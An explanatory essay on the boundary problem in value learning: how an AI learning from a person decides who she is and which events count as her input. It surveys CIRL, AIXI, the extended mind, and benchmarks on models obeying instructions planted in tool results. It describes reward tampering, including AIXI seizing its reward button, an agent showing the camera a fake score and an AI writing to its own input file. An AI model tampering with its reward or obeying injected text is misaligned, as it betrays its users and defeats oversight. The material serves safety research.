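# The boundary problem in value learning: how an AI can tell who the human is and what counts as the human's input

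## Value learning and the human it takes as given

The boundary problem in value learning is how an AI can tell which part of the world is the person it should learn from, and which events count as that person's choices. Value learning means building an AI that infers what a person wants from evidence, such as words, ratings or behaviour, and acts on the inference. People who work on AI safety distrust the alternative, in which a programmer writes the goal down in advance. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a paper by Nate Soares on value learning, gives the reason: a superintelligent machine would do what its program specifies, which could be a poor match for what its makers intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward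 for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

Learning the goal from a person avoids that kind of slip, but the AI then needs a person to learn from. In one example, an AI controls a screen in a room where a typist enters requests and replies on a keyboard. A camera films her and the keys, software logs every character, and a colleague in another office reads the logs later. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2023) uses a similar room, with a terminal and a camera but no colleague. Anyone who walks in can see whom the AI ought to serve, but it is hard to say how the AI could know this.

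### Inferring a want from behaviour

In formal work on value learning, a policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history of observations. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and a reward function does the same for single steps. The AI does not know the typist's utility function, so it assigns a probability to each of several candidates. It revises these probabilities by Bayesian updating, which multiplies each one by how probable the latest observation would be if that candidate were correct, then rescales them all to sum to one.

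Suppose the typist wants either short answers or long ones, and the AI starts by giving each a probability of 50%. She then presses a key marked "shorter". If a person who wants short answers would press it 90% of the time, and a person who wants long ones 30% of the time, multiplying each likelihood by 50% gives 0.45 and 0.15. The first is 75% of their total, so the AI now gives a 75% probability that she wants short answers. These likelihoods apply only if the typist pressed the key. If a faulty cable produced the signal, the AI would still calculate 75%, even though the signal is no evidence of what she wants.

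Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this sort of inference to whole stretches of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it a good choice. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) works out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then gives three algorithms for IRL. Usually many reward functions fit the behaviour, so a method needs some way to choose among them. It also needs an assumption about how competent the actor is. Some methods assume that she behaves perfectly, others that she picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that she mostly chooses well and sometimes errs.

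Ng and Russell define the task as inferring the reward function that an actor is optimising from measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. Before anyone can take those measurements, someone must have decided what the human actor is and which of the many events in the room are her behaviour.

More data does not help with this either. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah considers an AI that learns an explicit utility function good enough that, by maximising it, the AI would do better for people than they could do for themselves. He generously allows it unlimited computation and unlimited data, including data from putting a person into any simulated environment with fake memories. A commenter objected that, among other things, it is hard to point at what the human is. Shah replied that his next posts would make most of the commenter's points, but not that one. This is a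 fair way to divide up the work, but it means he assumes unlimited data about a person without explaining how the AI would identify that person.

### A game with a human player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two faults in plain IRL. The first is that a robot that simply adopts the reward function it infers will watch someone make coffee in the morning and start trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of getting coffee for the human. The second, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person acts as efficiently as she can, as though the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making, and the robot would learn more if she slowed down, explained the steps and showed it where the spare beans are.

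Their remedy is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a two-player game in which a human H and a robot R are on the same side. The definition has these components.

| Component | Meaning | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What the screen shows and what stands typed |
| A^H | The actions open to the human | The keys that the typist can press |
| A^R | The actions open to the robot | What the AI can display |
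| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How the display changes |
| Θ | The possible values of a reward parameter θ | How strongly the typist prefers short answers |
| R | The reward for a step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | How well that step serves the typist |
| P₀ | A probability distribution over the starting state and θ | What the AI believes before the first keypress |
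| γ | A discount factor that shrinks later rewards | How much less a good answer counts if it comes late |

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, even though the rules specify neither aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

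In their worked example, the human can make two items, so A^H contains two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot can then make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple 1 − θ, and the robot begins with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and ⅓, and it acts on the average, ⅙. At that value, ninety staples are worth 75, fifty of each kind are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

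The human can do better than choose the option with the highest reward on her own turn. At θ = 0.49, making two staples would give her 1.02 and making one of each only 1.00. But if making one of each leads the robot to make fifty of each, the robot's turn gives her 50, compared with 45.9 if it makes ninety staples. Over both turns, staples give her 92(1 − θ) and the mixture gives her 51, so making one of each is better for her when θ is between 41/92 and, by symmetry, 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 1/2.

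All of this depends on the robot seeing two staples and knowing that the human made them. The designer writes A^H, the human's set of possible actions, into the game before the robot has seen anything. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about which thing in the world is H, where H ends, or whether the action it registered is the one H took. If a colleague put two staples on the table, the robot would still move its estimate to ⅙.

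Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player with her own actions because they wanted to study teaching. An earlier model by Fern and others treated the human as part of the environment, which gave her no incentive to teach. Later work has dropped some of the other idealisations. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell granted that people may not know their own θ at the start, and described a later model in which the person finds out what she likes by trying things. That model relaxes the assumption about what the human knows, but doesn't address which events count as her actions.

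His interviewer, Daniel Filan, came closer to that question when he observed that if the human's actions include typing on a keyboard, then in one equilibrium of the game she types out her reward function and leaves the rest to the robot. Hadfield-Menell called this solution brittle because the robot has to decode the symbols exactly as she encoded them. If the two codes differ, it may serve her arbitrarily badly. So it matters a good deal whether a keypress is an action in the task or a message about it, and in CIRL the modeller decides that in advance.

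### AIXI and its ports

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that works in cycles. It takes an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every program that could be producing these perceptions. Each program is a hypothesis, a complete description of how the world might work. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen and weights the rest by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then looks ahead through every sequence of actions and perceptions to the end of its life and takes the action with the highest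 expected total reward.

The designer may choose any finite set of actions and perceptions, which then stay fixed. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI. Its observations come from a camera and a microphone, its actions drive a loudspeaker and motors, and its reward combines the state of its battery with praise or punishment from a teacher.

CIRL defines a set of actions for the human, whereas AIXI defines inputs and outputs only for the machine. AIXI's teacher is somewhere inside the programs that predict the next reward, and the definition does not mark which parts of those programs represent the teacher and which represent the furniture. AIXI does not need that distinction because it aims to maximize reward rather than to do what the teacher wants. For the same reason, it has a motive to seize the reward button if there is one, which is a case of tampering with the evidence.

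Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI dualistic. They compare them to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. Single-agent reinforcement learning also typically assumes a clean split between agent and environment, with well-defined channels for actions and observations, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

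The assumption is nearly true of a chess program but plainly false of the typist, who is what Demski and Garrabrant call an embedded agent. She is made of the same stuff as the room, parts of her can change, and there is no boundary where the world stops and her observations begin. An AI that wants to treat her as a player must find or invent the input and output channels that CIRL supplies.

AIXI's way of describing the world makes this harder. Kosoy points out that AIXI judges a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that turns the agent's actions into its observations. Physicists judge a theory by its equations for particles and fields, which would become far more complicated if they had to predict the colour of each point on somebody's retina. AIXI's utility also depends only on what it observes directly, while people care about many things they never see, such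 as how many others suffer from malaria. The AI doesn't observe the typist directly either. The camera image is evidence of her, so the AI's model of the world needs to represent her as something separate from the image.

### Three questions about the typist

Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system that learns what humans want could robustly identify humans in the world, and they warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to an agent that seizes its own reward signal. Kosoy breaks the problem up further. Her discussion yields three questions:

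1. Which system is the human? The world also contains other people, animals, other AIs and perhaps the AI's own descendants.
2. Where does the boundary lie, that is, the division between what counts as the person and what counts as her surroundings? Muscles and the surface of the brain are among the candidates.
3. How does the AI's internal concept come to refer to that system and not to a stand-in? If sensors on a person's muscles send signals to an AI, Kosoy asks, will it learn a pointer to the muscles or to the sensors?

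A designer can settle all of these questions by declaring the keyboard a fixed port, meaning an input channel named in advance. The human is then whoever sends characters, the boundary runs along the keys, and the AI's concept refers to the character stream. That is good enough for a dictation program. In theory, the questions are not wholly separate. Kosoy hopes that one mathematical test for agents would settle both the boundary and the reference, and that another rule would settle user identification, the choice of whose values to serve. Still, an AI in the room can get any one of the questions wrong while getting the others right.

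The AI can draw a sensible line around a human body, and have a concept that refers to a living human rather than a file, but still choose the wrong person: the colleague instead of the typist. This is an easy mistake for the AI to make. If the colleague's notes on the logs decide which version of the AI stays in service, his wishes plainly shape what appears on the screen. When the typist asks for a full explanation of a letter from the tax office, the AI writes only two lines because the colleague likes logs he can read in a minute.

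An AI can also identify the right person but misplace the boundary around her, for example by counting a typist's predictive-text software as part of her. When she is in a hurry, she lets the software's wrong word endings stand. The AI mistakes the resulting stock phrases for her taste, and week by week its answers grow stiffer to suit a preference that came from the vendor's word list. A boundary can also be too tight, since an AI that counted only her fingertips as part of her would ignore her when she shook her head at the camera.

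An AI's concept of the human's input can refer to the wrong thing even when the designers have specified the right person and put the boundary in the right place. Suppose they intend the input to be the movements of a typist's fingers, and they train the AI on months of keystrokes during which the log file matched those movements perfectly. A concept that refers to her fingers and one that refers to the file will have predicted every keystroke equally well, so Bayesian updating leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the AI has settled on the file, nobody will notice until a script corrupts the file or the AI finds that it can write to it. The AI will then carry on if the file reads "continue", even though the typist pressed "stop".

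## Where the boundary of a person could be drawn

A boundary around the typist determines which inputs count as her observations and which outputs count as her actions. An AI that learns from her needs to know both. If she orders coffee after reading on the screen that the tea has run out, her order is weak evidence of which drink she prefers, and the AI can account for that only if it counts the notice among her observations.

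### From the log file to the inner voice

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks what a person's inputs and outputs are, without choosing an answer. They might be the light that falls on the retina and the contraction of muscles, or the electrical potentials across the membranes of neurons, either at the physical surface of the brain or at the edge of the cortex, its folded outer layer. She also asks whether inner monologue should be included. The logged keystroke is not on her list, but it is a natural candidate for the outermost boundary because a fixed port like the one in the typist's room puts the boundary there.

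| Boundary | What comes in | What goes out | What lies inside | How an AI could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged keystroke | Text on the screen | Characters in the log | Her body, the keyboard, the cable and the logging software | By reading the file |
| Retina and muscles | Light on the retina | Muscle contractions | The nervous system | By camera for most movements; by inference from her gaze for the light |
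| Surface of the brain | Nerve signals that reach the brain | Nerve signals that leave it | The brain | By electrodes, or by inference from her body |
| Edge of the cortex | Signals from deeper parts of the brain | Signals to those parts | The cortex | By electrodes inside the skull |
| Inner monologue | Sentences she hears in her head | Sentences she forms there | Whatever composes and heeds them | Mostly from her own reports |

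Engineers like using the log as the boundary because it requires no guessing. But it treats everything that affects the file as part of the typist, including a sticking key or a colleague who leans over to type a word. It leaves out her sighs, as well as the half-typed order she deleted, unless the software logs deletions. The boundary is also crude for what she observes, because the AI would assume she saw all text on the screen, even text that appeared while she was out of the room.

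Moving the boundary to her eyes and muscles puts the keyboard outside it. If she presses the right key and the wrong letter appears, the error is now the keyboard's. But a sneeze is a muscle contraction just as a keypress is, and when a cramp makes her finger double a letter, this boundary counts both letters as hers. It also counts more than she takes in, since light from a notice in the corner of the screen can reach her retina without her noticing it.

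A boundary at the surface of the brain places the cramp outside the person, along with the spinal cord, which handles some reflexes on its own. If she touches a hot cup, her hand pulls back before her brain has done much, so on this view the withdrawal happens to her and she learns of it a moment later. That seems acceptable. This boundary also has an advantage, because someone whose spinal injury leaves her unable to move still sends signals outward across it.

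Moving the boundary inward to the cortex starts to create problems. The hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, helps produce thirst. If the boundary runs around the cortex, thirst becomes a signal that reaches the typist from outside, like glare from the window. An AI that adopted this boundary might see no difference between bringing her a drink and silencing the signal. Most people would think an AI that silenced the signal had misunderstood her.

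A person's inner monologue could be placed inside the boundary or treated as input and output. If the sentences a person forms silently are outputs, then thinking "I'd better have tea, I'm sleeping badly" is something she did, and it counts as evidence much as a typed order would. She also hears the sentence and acts on it, so it is an input as well. If the monologue lies inside the boundary, it is only a step in a calculation. Kosoy suspects that a version of her theory for agents that reason about their own computations would class some of a person's inner mental life as input and output, though she marks this as speculation. Including the monologue could help an AI learn a person's values, because people admit things to themselves that they would not type with a colleague reading the logs. But they also rehearse opinions they reject and imagine doing things they would never do, and an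 AI that read all of this as choice would misunderstand them.

An AI in the typist's room has only a file and a camera image, so it can observe almost none of these boundaries. Drawing the boundary further in changes what the AI takes this data to be evidence of, which can reverse its conclusion even though it has no new data.

### Tea, coffee and a faulty keyboard

Suppose the typist prefers either tea or coffee, and the AI initially gives each a probability of 0.5. She picks her preferred drink with probability 0.88; otherwise she wants a change or isn't paying attention. One key orders tea and another orders coffee. The log shows "coffee".

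If the boundary is drawn at the log, the logged word counts as her choice. A coffee drinker would produce that word with probability 0.88 and a tea drinker with probability 0.12. The priors are equal and the two likelihoods sum to one, so the AI assigns a probability of 0.88 to her preferring coffee.

If the boundary is instead drawn at the key she intended to press, and the keyboard swaps the two keys 20% of the time, a coffee drinker can produce the word "coffee" in two ways. She can choose coffee and have the keyboard work (0.88 × 0.8 = 0.704), or choose tea and have it swap the keys (0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024), for a total probability of 0.728. For a tea drinker, the total is 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.272. The AI should now give a probability of about 0.73 to her being a coffee drinker.

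If the keyboard swaps the keys 60% of the time, the figures are 0.88 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.424 for the coffee drinker and 0.576 for the tea drinker. The probability that she prefers coffee falls to 0.42, so an AI that had to guess should now bring her tea. With a swap rate of *s*, the probability that she prefers coffee is 0.88 − 0.76*s*, which falls below one half when *s* rises above one half. An AI that knew the keyboard always swapped the keys would learn as much from it as from a perfect keyboard.

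The disagreement grows with further orders. After three logged coffees in a row, an AI that draws the boundary at the log is 99.7% sure that she prefers coffee. An AI that draws it at the intended key, and knows that the keyboard swaps each press independently with 60% probability, is only 29% sure.

The AI could account for the swap rate and reach 0.42 without placing the boundary at the intended key. It could leave the boundary at the log and treat the typist and her keyboard as a single chooser who gets the preferred drink only 42.4% of the time. Placing the boundary at the intended key is still useful because it separates the person's choices, which will stay the same, from the keyboard, which a technician can change in two minutes. The 0.88 describes how a person chooses a drink, which the AI might have learned by watching people at a counter. It applies to the log only if nothing lies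 between the person and the log. If someone replaces the keyboard, the 0.88 still holds, but the 42.4% is wrong.

A harder problem is that the AI has to find out the swap rate. A coffee drinker whose keyboard swaps 60% of the time will log "coffee" on 42.4% of occasions, and so will a tea drinker whose keyboard swaps 40% of the time (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.4). The AI couldn't tell them apart from their logs, however many it collected. If the order also appears on the screen, and the user looks at it and lets it stand, that is some evidence that she wanted it, but the AI needs to know that she looked. A cleaner remedy is to watch her use the keyboard when the AI already knows what she is trying to type.

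### Learning what a person meant to do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on much the same idea, but they place the mismatch in the user's beliefs rather than in the hardware. Someone who misunderstands how a machine responds will press keys that look foolish but would be sensible if the machine worked as she imagines. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats those key presses as random error or, worse, as evidence that she wanted the result she got.

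The method first has people perform training tasks whose reward function the designers already know. It then searches for an internal model (a set of beliefs about which state follows from which action) under which those actions would have been good. Like many IRL methods, it allows for occasional errors, but it calculates the value of each action from what the person believes the action will do. The algorithm adjusts the beliefs and values together to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty wherever the values don't follow from the beliefs and rewards. It can then use the internal model on a new task to interpret each keypress as an attempt to reach the state the person expected.

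With a single training task the method can go badly wrong. If every demonstration is of someone heading for the same spot, her behaviour fits the hypothesis that she believes every key leads there. Reddy and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They use several tasks with different goals, and they can also require that the internal model stays close to the real machine by supposing that whatever the person expects is something the machine could do in response to some other key:

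T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) · f(a_int | s, a)

*a* is the action she took in state *s*, *a_int* is the action she intended, and the sum runs over all possible intended actions. T is what she expects to happen next, and T_real is what the machine would do. The function *f* is the probability that someone who took *a* would have taken *a_int* if she had understood the controls. It is similar to the keyboard's swap rate, and it explicitly places the boundary at the intended action.

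In simulation, where the true beliefs were known, the method recovered them in both a simple grid world and a continuous two-dimensional one. Standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from simulated users with mistaken beliefs, but it learned accurate rewards once it had the internal model. A rival method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time did much worse, though still better than random behaviour, roughly as one would expect from the tea and coffee logs.

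Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game had six actions and nine landing sites, each a separate task. Everyone played with and without assistance. With assistance, the system used a model learned from unassisted play to infer which state the player was trying to reach, then took the action that would come closest to producing that state in the real game. Unassisted players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. The learned model had a slower game speed than the real game, which fits that mistake.

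With assistance, the players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also switched between actions far more quickly, at 84 actions a minute against 18. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), bear directly on where to put the boundary:

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
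| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |

The first difference is not statistically significant, but the other three are. So the players distinguished between what they pressed and what they meant, and they felt that the unassisted game fell short only in doing what they meant.

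The evidence comes from only twelve people playing one game. Assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier regardless of what players believed about gravity. Reddy and colleagues concede that nobody can check the learned model against a real player's beliefs, so they rely on the fact that it helped. The procedure has to start with tasks whose goal the designers already know. The typist, for example, could copy a page of known text so that the AI learns how her keyboard and fingers distort what she means to type. Someone would still have to make sure that she is the one typing and that she is trying to copy the text correctly.

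### Whether the intentions are in there at all

The boundaries considered so far differ over where a person's choices become output. Alex Flint, who has written about AI alignment on the *Alignment Forum*, raises the more basic question of why we should expect to find a person's intentions inside any such boundary.

Flint groups inverse reinforcement learning with every other scheme in which an AI extracts something from one part of the world and uses it to guide how it acts on the whole. He imagines someone who wants to build an AI to help a rainforest and the people who live in it, and who proposes to learn what "help" means by studying one inhabitant's toe. However clever the method is and however long it runs, it will fail, because a toe doesn't contain that information. A live rabbit hardly seems better. A human brain seems better to many people, but Flint asks why, and whether a child's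 brain, an embryo or a strand of DNA would also do. Someone who could simulate the embryo's growth ought to be able to get from the embryo to the adult brain.

One reader replied that a toe may hold more information about a person's values than Flint allows, because a powerful enough AI can infer a great deal from very little. The reader thought the danger was that the AI would find some values in the toe and pick the wrong ones. This is partly right, since the cells of a toe contain the person's whole genome. But the typist's genome didn't change when she first tasted tea, so it holds no record of any preference she formed by drinking it.

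Flint bases his own view on introspection and presents it as a conjecture. His intentions have changed at every level through his dealings with the world, so much of what shaped them was once outside him. He expects this to continue, and would not trust a scheme that looked for his deepest intentions in his body and brain as they are today. He finds it highly plausible that someone could read a person's current intentions from the state of her head, but he doubts that the future course of those intentions could be found there too.

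The kind of policy Kosoy wants the AI to recover partly addresses this. A policy also covers histories that never happen, so it includes what the typist would do after reading a book she has never opened. In that sense, everything about how she would change is already inside the boundary. But the policy doesn't specify which books she will come across, so nobody could work out from it alone what she will want next year. I think both claims can be true, since Flint's is about where her future intentions come from, and the existence of a policy only guarantees that there is something inside her for the world to act on. The instruction "find out what she wants" is therefore incomplete until somebody adds a date, or a set of experiences for her to have had.

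### Otto's notebook

Flint's doubts are about influences that have not yet reached the person. Philosophers have argued for nearly thirty years about whether something a person already carries could be part of their mind. In their 1998 essay on the extended mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address there and goes.

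Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. In their example, Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Inga believed this before she recalled it, and they say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. Otto's notebook qualifies, though not every reference book would, because he always has it with him, can easily get at its contents, trusts them automatically, and consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition was necessary.

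Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that close coupling between Otto's brain and a notebook doesn't make the notebook part of his mind, any more than coupling turns other causes of thought into thoughts. They also argue that ink marks have meaning only by convention, whereas mental states have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert objects on more empirical grounds that human memory has distinctive features a notebook lacks. For example, people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. He thinks science loses nothing by describing Otto as a man whose mind ends at his skin and who relies heavily on a tool.

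The wording matters more for an AI that learns from Otto than for psychology, where Rupert may well be right that it makes little difference. Suppose the AI writes in Otto's notebook that he no longer likes museums. If the boundary is at his skin, Otto has received false information, which a good enough model of him might allow for, but if the boundary includes the notebook, the AI has altered Otto. If the AI then consults the notebook to find out what he likes, it is reading what it wrote itself. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

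Whether or not their conditions are the right test for a mind, they also help decide which things in the typist's room count as part of her. The log file fails them because she never consults it. A page of notes that she keeps beside the keyboard might pass. The predictive-text software is always there and easy to reach, but she never endorsed its wrong endings, so on the stricter version of the test those endings are not hers.

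A conversational AI is a harder case. In a 2025 paper on generative AI, Clark argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems from their brains and outside resources, and that they now need to get better at judging what to trust and when. Suppose the typist asks an assistant about everything, can reach it all day and immediately believes its answers. The assistant meets the first three of the 1998 conditions, but its new answers fail the fourth because she cannot have endorsed them in the past. If someone drops that condition, as Clark and Chalmers were tempted to do, the assistant is partly inside the person whose wants it is meant to learn, and some of the evidence it gathers about her is evidence about itself. This seems to me a good reason for an AI designer to keep the fourth condition, even if philosophers of mind can do without it.

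### The message labelled "user"

Current AI assistants avoid these difficulties by taking the person's input through a fixed port. The software around a language model keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. A system message usually contains instructions from the operator, the business that runs the service. A user message is supposed to contain the person's words, an assistant message contains the model's reply, and a tool message contains search results or the contents of a file. The application assigns these roles when it assembles the conversation. A template then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, and adds marker tokens to show where each role begins.

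The model has to infer which role a sentence belongs to from the markers and wording around it, and how well it does this depends on its training. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formally describes the usual design, in which a trusted text and an untrusted text form one sequence and a single function turns every token of both into a list of numbers, its embedding. No tag then distinguishes a trusted embedding from an untrusted one.

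Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, give a definition that makes this measurable. They treat a language model *g* as a function of two texts, an instruction to carry out and some data to process. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra request *x*, the probe. The separation score is the average of

D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much two distributions of replies differ. A model that merely glued the two texts together would score zero, because it would reply in the same way wherever the probe stood.

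Nobody can calculate this score exactly, so the researchers check the model's reply for a word that shows it answered a request. In one example, the model is told to classify the mood of a text that ends with a request to name a group of crows. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the request; otherwise, it has treated the request as part of the text. The practical score considers only the requests that the model answers when they appear among the instructions, and is the share of these that it leaves unanswered when they appear in the data.

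On 9,160 such items, nine older models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the more capable models in a family tended to score lower. A carefully chosen prompt explaining which part was which raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But these models also answered fewer of the probes they were supposed to answer (50.0%, down from 67.8%), so part of the gain came from the models becoming worse at following instructions anywhere. Zverev and colleagues guess that a real solution will need a change of architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes such a change and uses the same test.

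Zverev and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of these scores that matters for the boundary problem. They put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user message. Developers train assistants to do what user messages ask, so a model that answered the question about crows may have been treating the user port exactly as intended. It matters more to the typist whether a model mistakes somebody else's text for her wishes.

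*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Half of the overall score covers conflicts between the system message and the user. The other half covers instructions that appear in a tool result, such as a web page or an email, when the user has asked for something else. A model passes if it doesn't follow them. Across 32 model configurations, the average pass rate was 84.6% when the user's request conflicted with the system message and 69.6% when a tool result conflicted with the user's task. Without any conflict, the same models succeeded on about 97% and 98% of tasks, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain the lower pass rates.

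Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every category of tool conflict at 100%, GPT 5.4 averaged 97.2%, and Qwen 3 235B averaged 5.4%. Models also protected some of the user's wishes much better than others. In 94.0% of cases they refused to close support tickets that the user had not mentioned, but they kept to the expected language only 45.9% of the time when a tool result contained an instruction to reply in another. A detailed warning in the system message about trusting tool results raised the average pass rate from 63.4% to 76.2%. McCauley and colleagues work for a company that sells AI security. A language model judged some of the replies, although its verdicts matched human ones on all 300 that they checked.

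A model could achieve a high pass rate without relying on the role label. A system message normally comes first, has its own role and is worded like a policy, and any of the three might explain why a model obeys it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they were delivered. They tested 14 open models, most of them both with and without a thinking step, which made 26 set-ups, and collected nearly 1.9 million replies.

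The order of instructions mattered a great deal. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. When an operator's policy came first in the system message and conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank system over developer over user messages, followed the policy in most cases when they acted at all. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 set-ups followed the policy less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it was in the real system message than when the same words were in a user message under a label. Laddha and colleagues suggest a possible reason: the templates also put the tool descriptions in the system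 message, so moving the policy there changes the text around it as well as its role. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which have no such tools. The instructions were mostly single lines of synthetic text, and the study included no large commercial models, so the figures may not carry over to them. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies that chose a side in a two-way conflict mentioned or hedged the conflict, which is a concern for anyone relying on the model to ask when in doubt.

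*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) similarly found that, of eight models, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for some the channel made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations contained a readable signal of which side it would follow. Adjusting that signal raised the rate at which it obeyed the system message from 13% to 53%. The researchers tested this on only one model and four kinds of conflict, so the result is preliminary. If it holds up, a model may carry more information about its sources than its replies show.

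Even a model that kept the roles perfectly apart would know only which role a text was assigned, not who wrote it. In the experiments of Laddha and colleagues, a note that an assistant had saved in an earlier session came back as a user message, with a line explaining what it was. Without that line, the assistant's own words would carry the user's authority. Anything a colleague typed at the user's keyboard would carry it too.

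## The person or the record of the person

Suppose the typist ends each session by setting a dial from 0 to 1 to show how well the AI served her, and a camera reads the dial. If she has always set it honestly and the camera has always worked, the AI can explain a year of ratings in at least two ways. The ratings might follow how satisfied she was or whatever the camera saw. As with her fingers and the log file, both explanations predict every rating equally well, so no amount of such data changes the odds between them.

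So the AI's choice between the two explanations depends entirely on their starting odds. An AI that weights hypotheses by simplicity gives better odds to the explanation that takes fewer bits, and these two are nearly the same. Both use a model of typists, dials and cameras, which an AI that works among people needs anyway, and they differ only in which part of that model supplies the ratings. Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the physics inside a world-model doesn't determine which part of it becomes the agent's input. That requires a separate rule, which takes extra bits to specify. "How satisfied she is" and "what the camera sees" are two such rules, and it would be surprising if the one about her satisfaction were much shorter.

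### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in their 2022 paper "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" that this ambiguity could lead to catastrophe. They first suppose the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, software reads the digits, and a reinforcement learner receives the number as its reward. Nobody has chosen the wrong goal in this example, and Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that this is why he dislikes the phrase "specification gaming". The phrase suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the trouble, but he thinks the trouble arises because every reward has to reach the agent through some physical process.

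The agent's past rewards fit two models, which Cohen calls distal and proximal. Reward equals the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal one. An agent convinced of the distal model can raise its reward only by improving the world, though Cohen allows that it might still seek power to make sure of the result. An agent convinced of the proximal model could do just as well by showing the camera a card with a 1 written on it. Under six assumptions, an agent that considers both models will seize the camera.

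The argument's first assumption is that a very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person does. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it must spend the early rounds guessing what earns points and testing those guesses.

Many reinforcement learners don't do this. Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming the agent's goal. One of Cohen's interviewers compared this process to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where the dogs never learn that anyone is choosing. People seem to be another example, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants but few care much about that.

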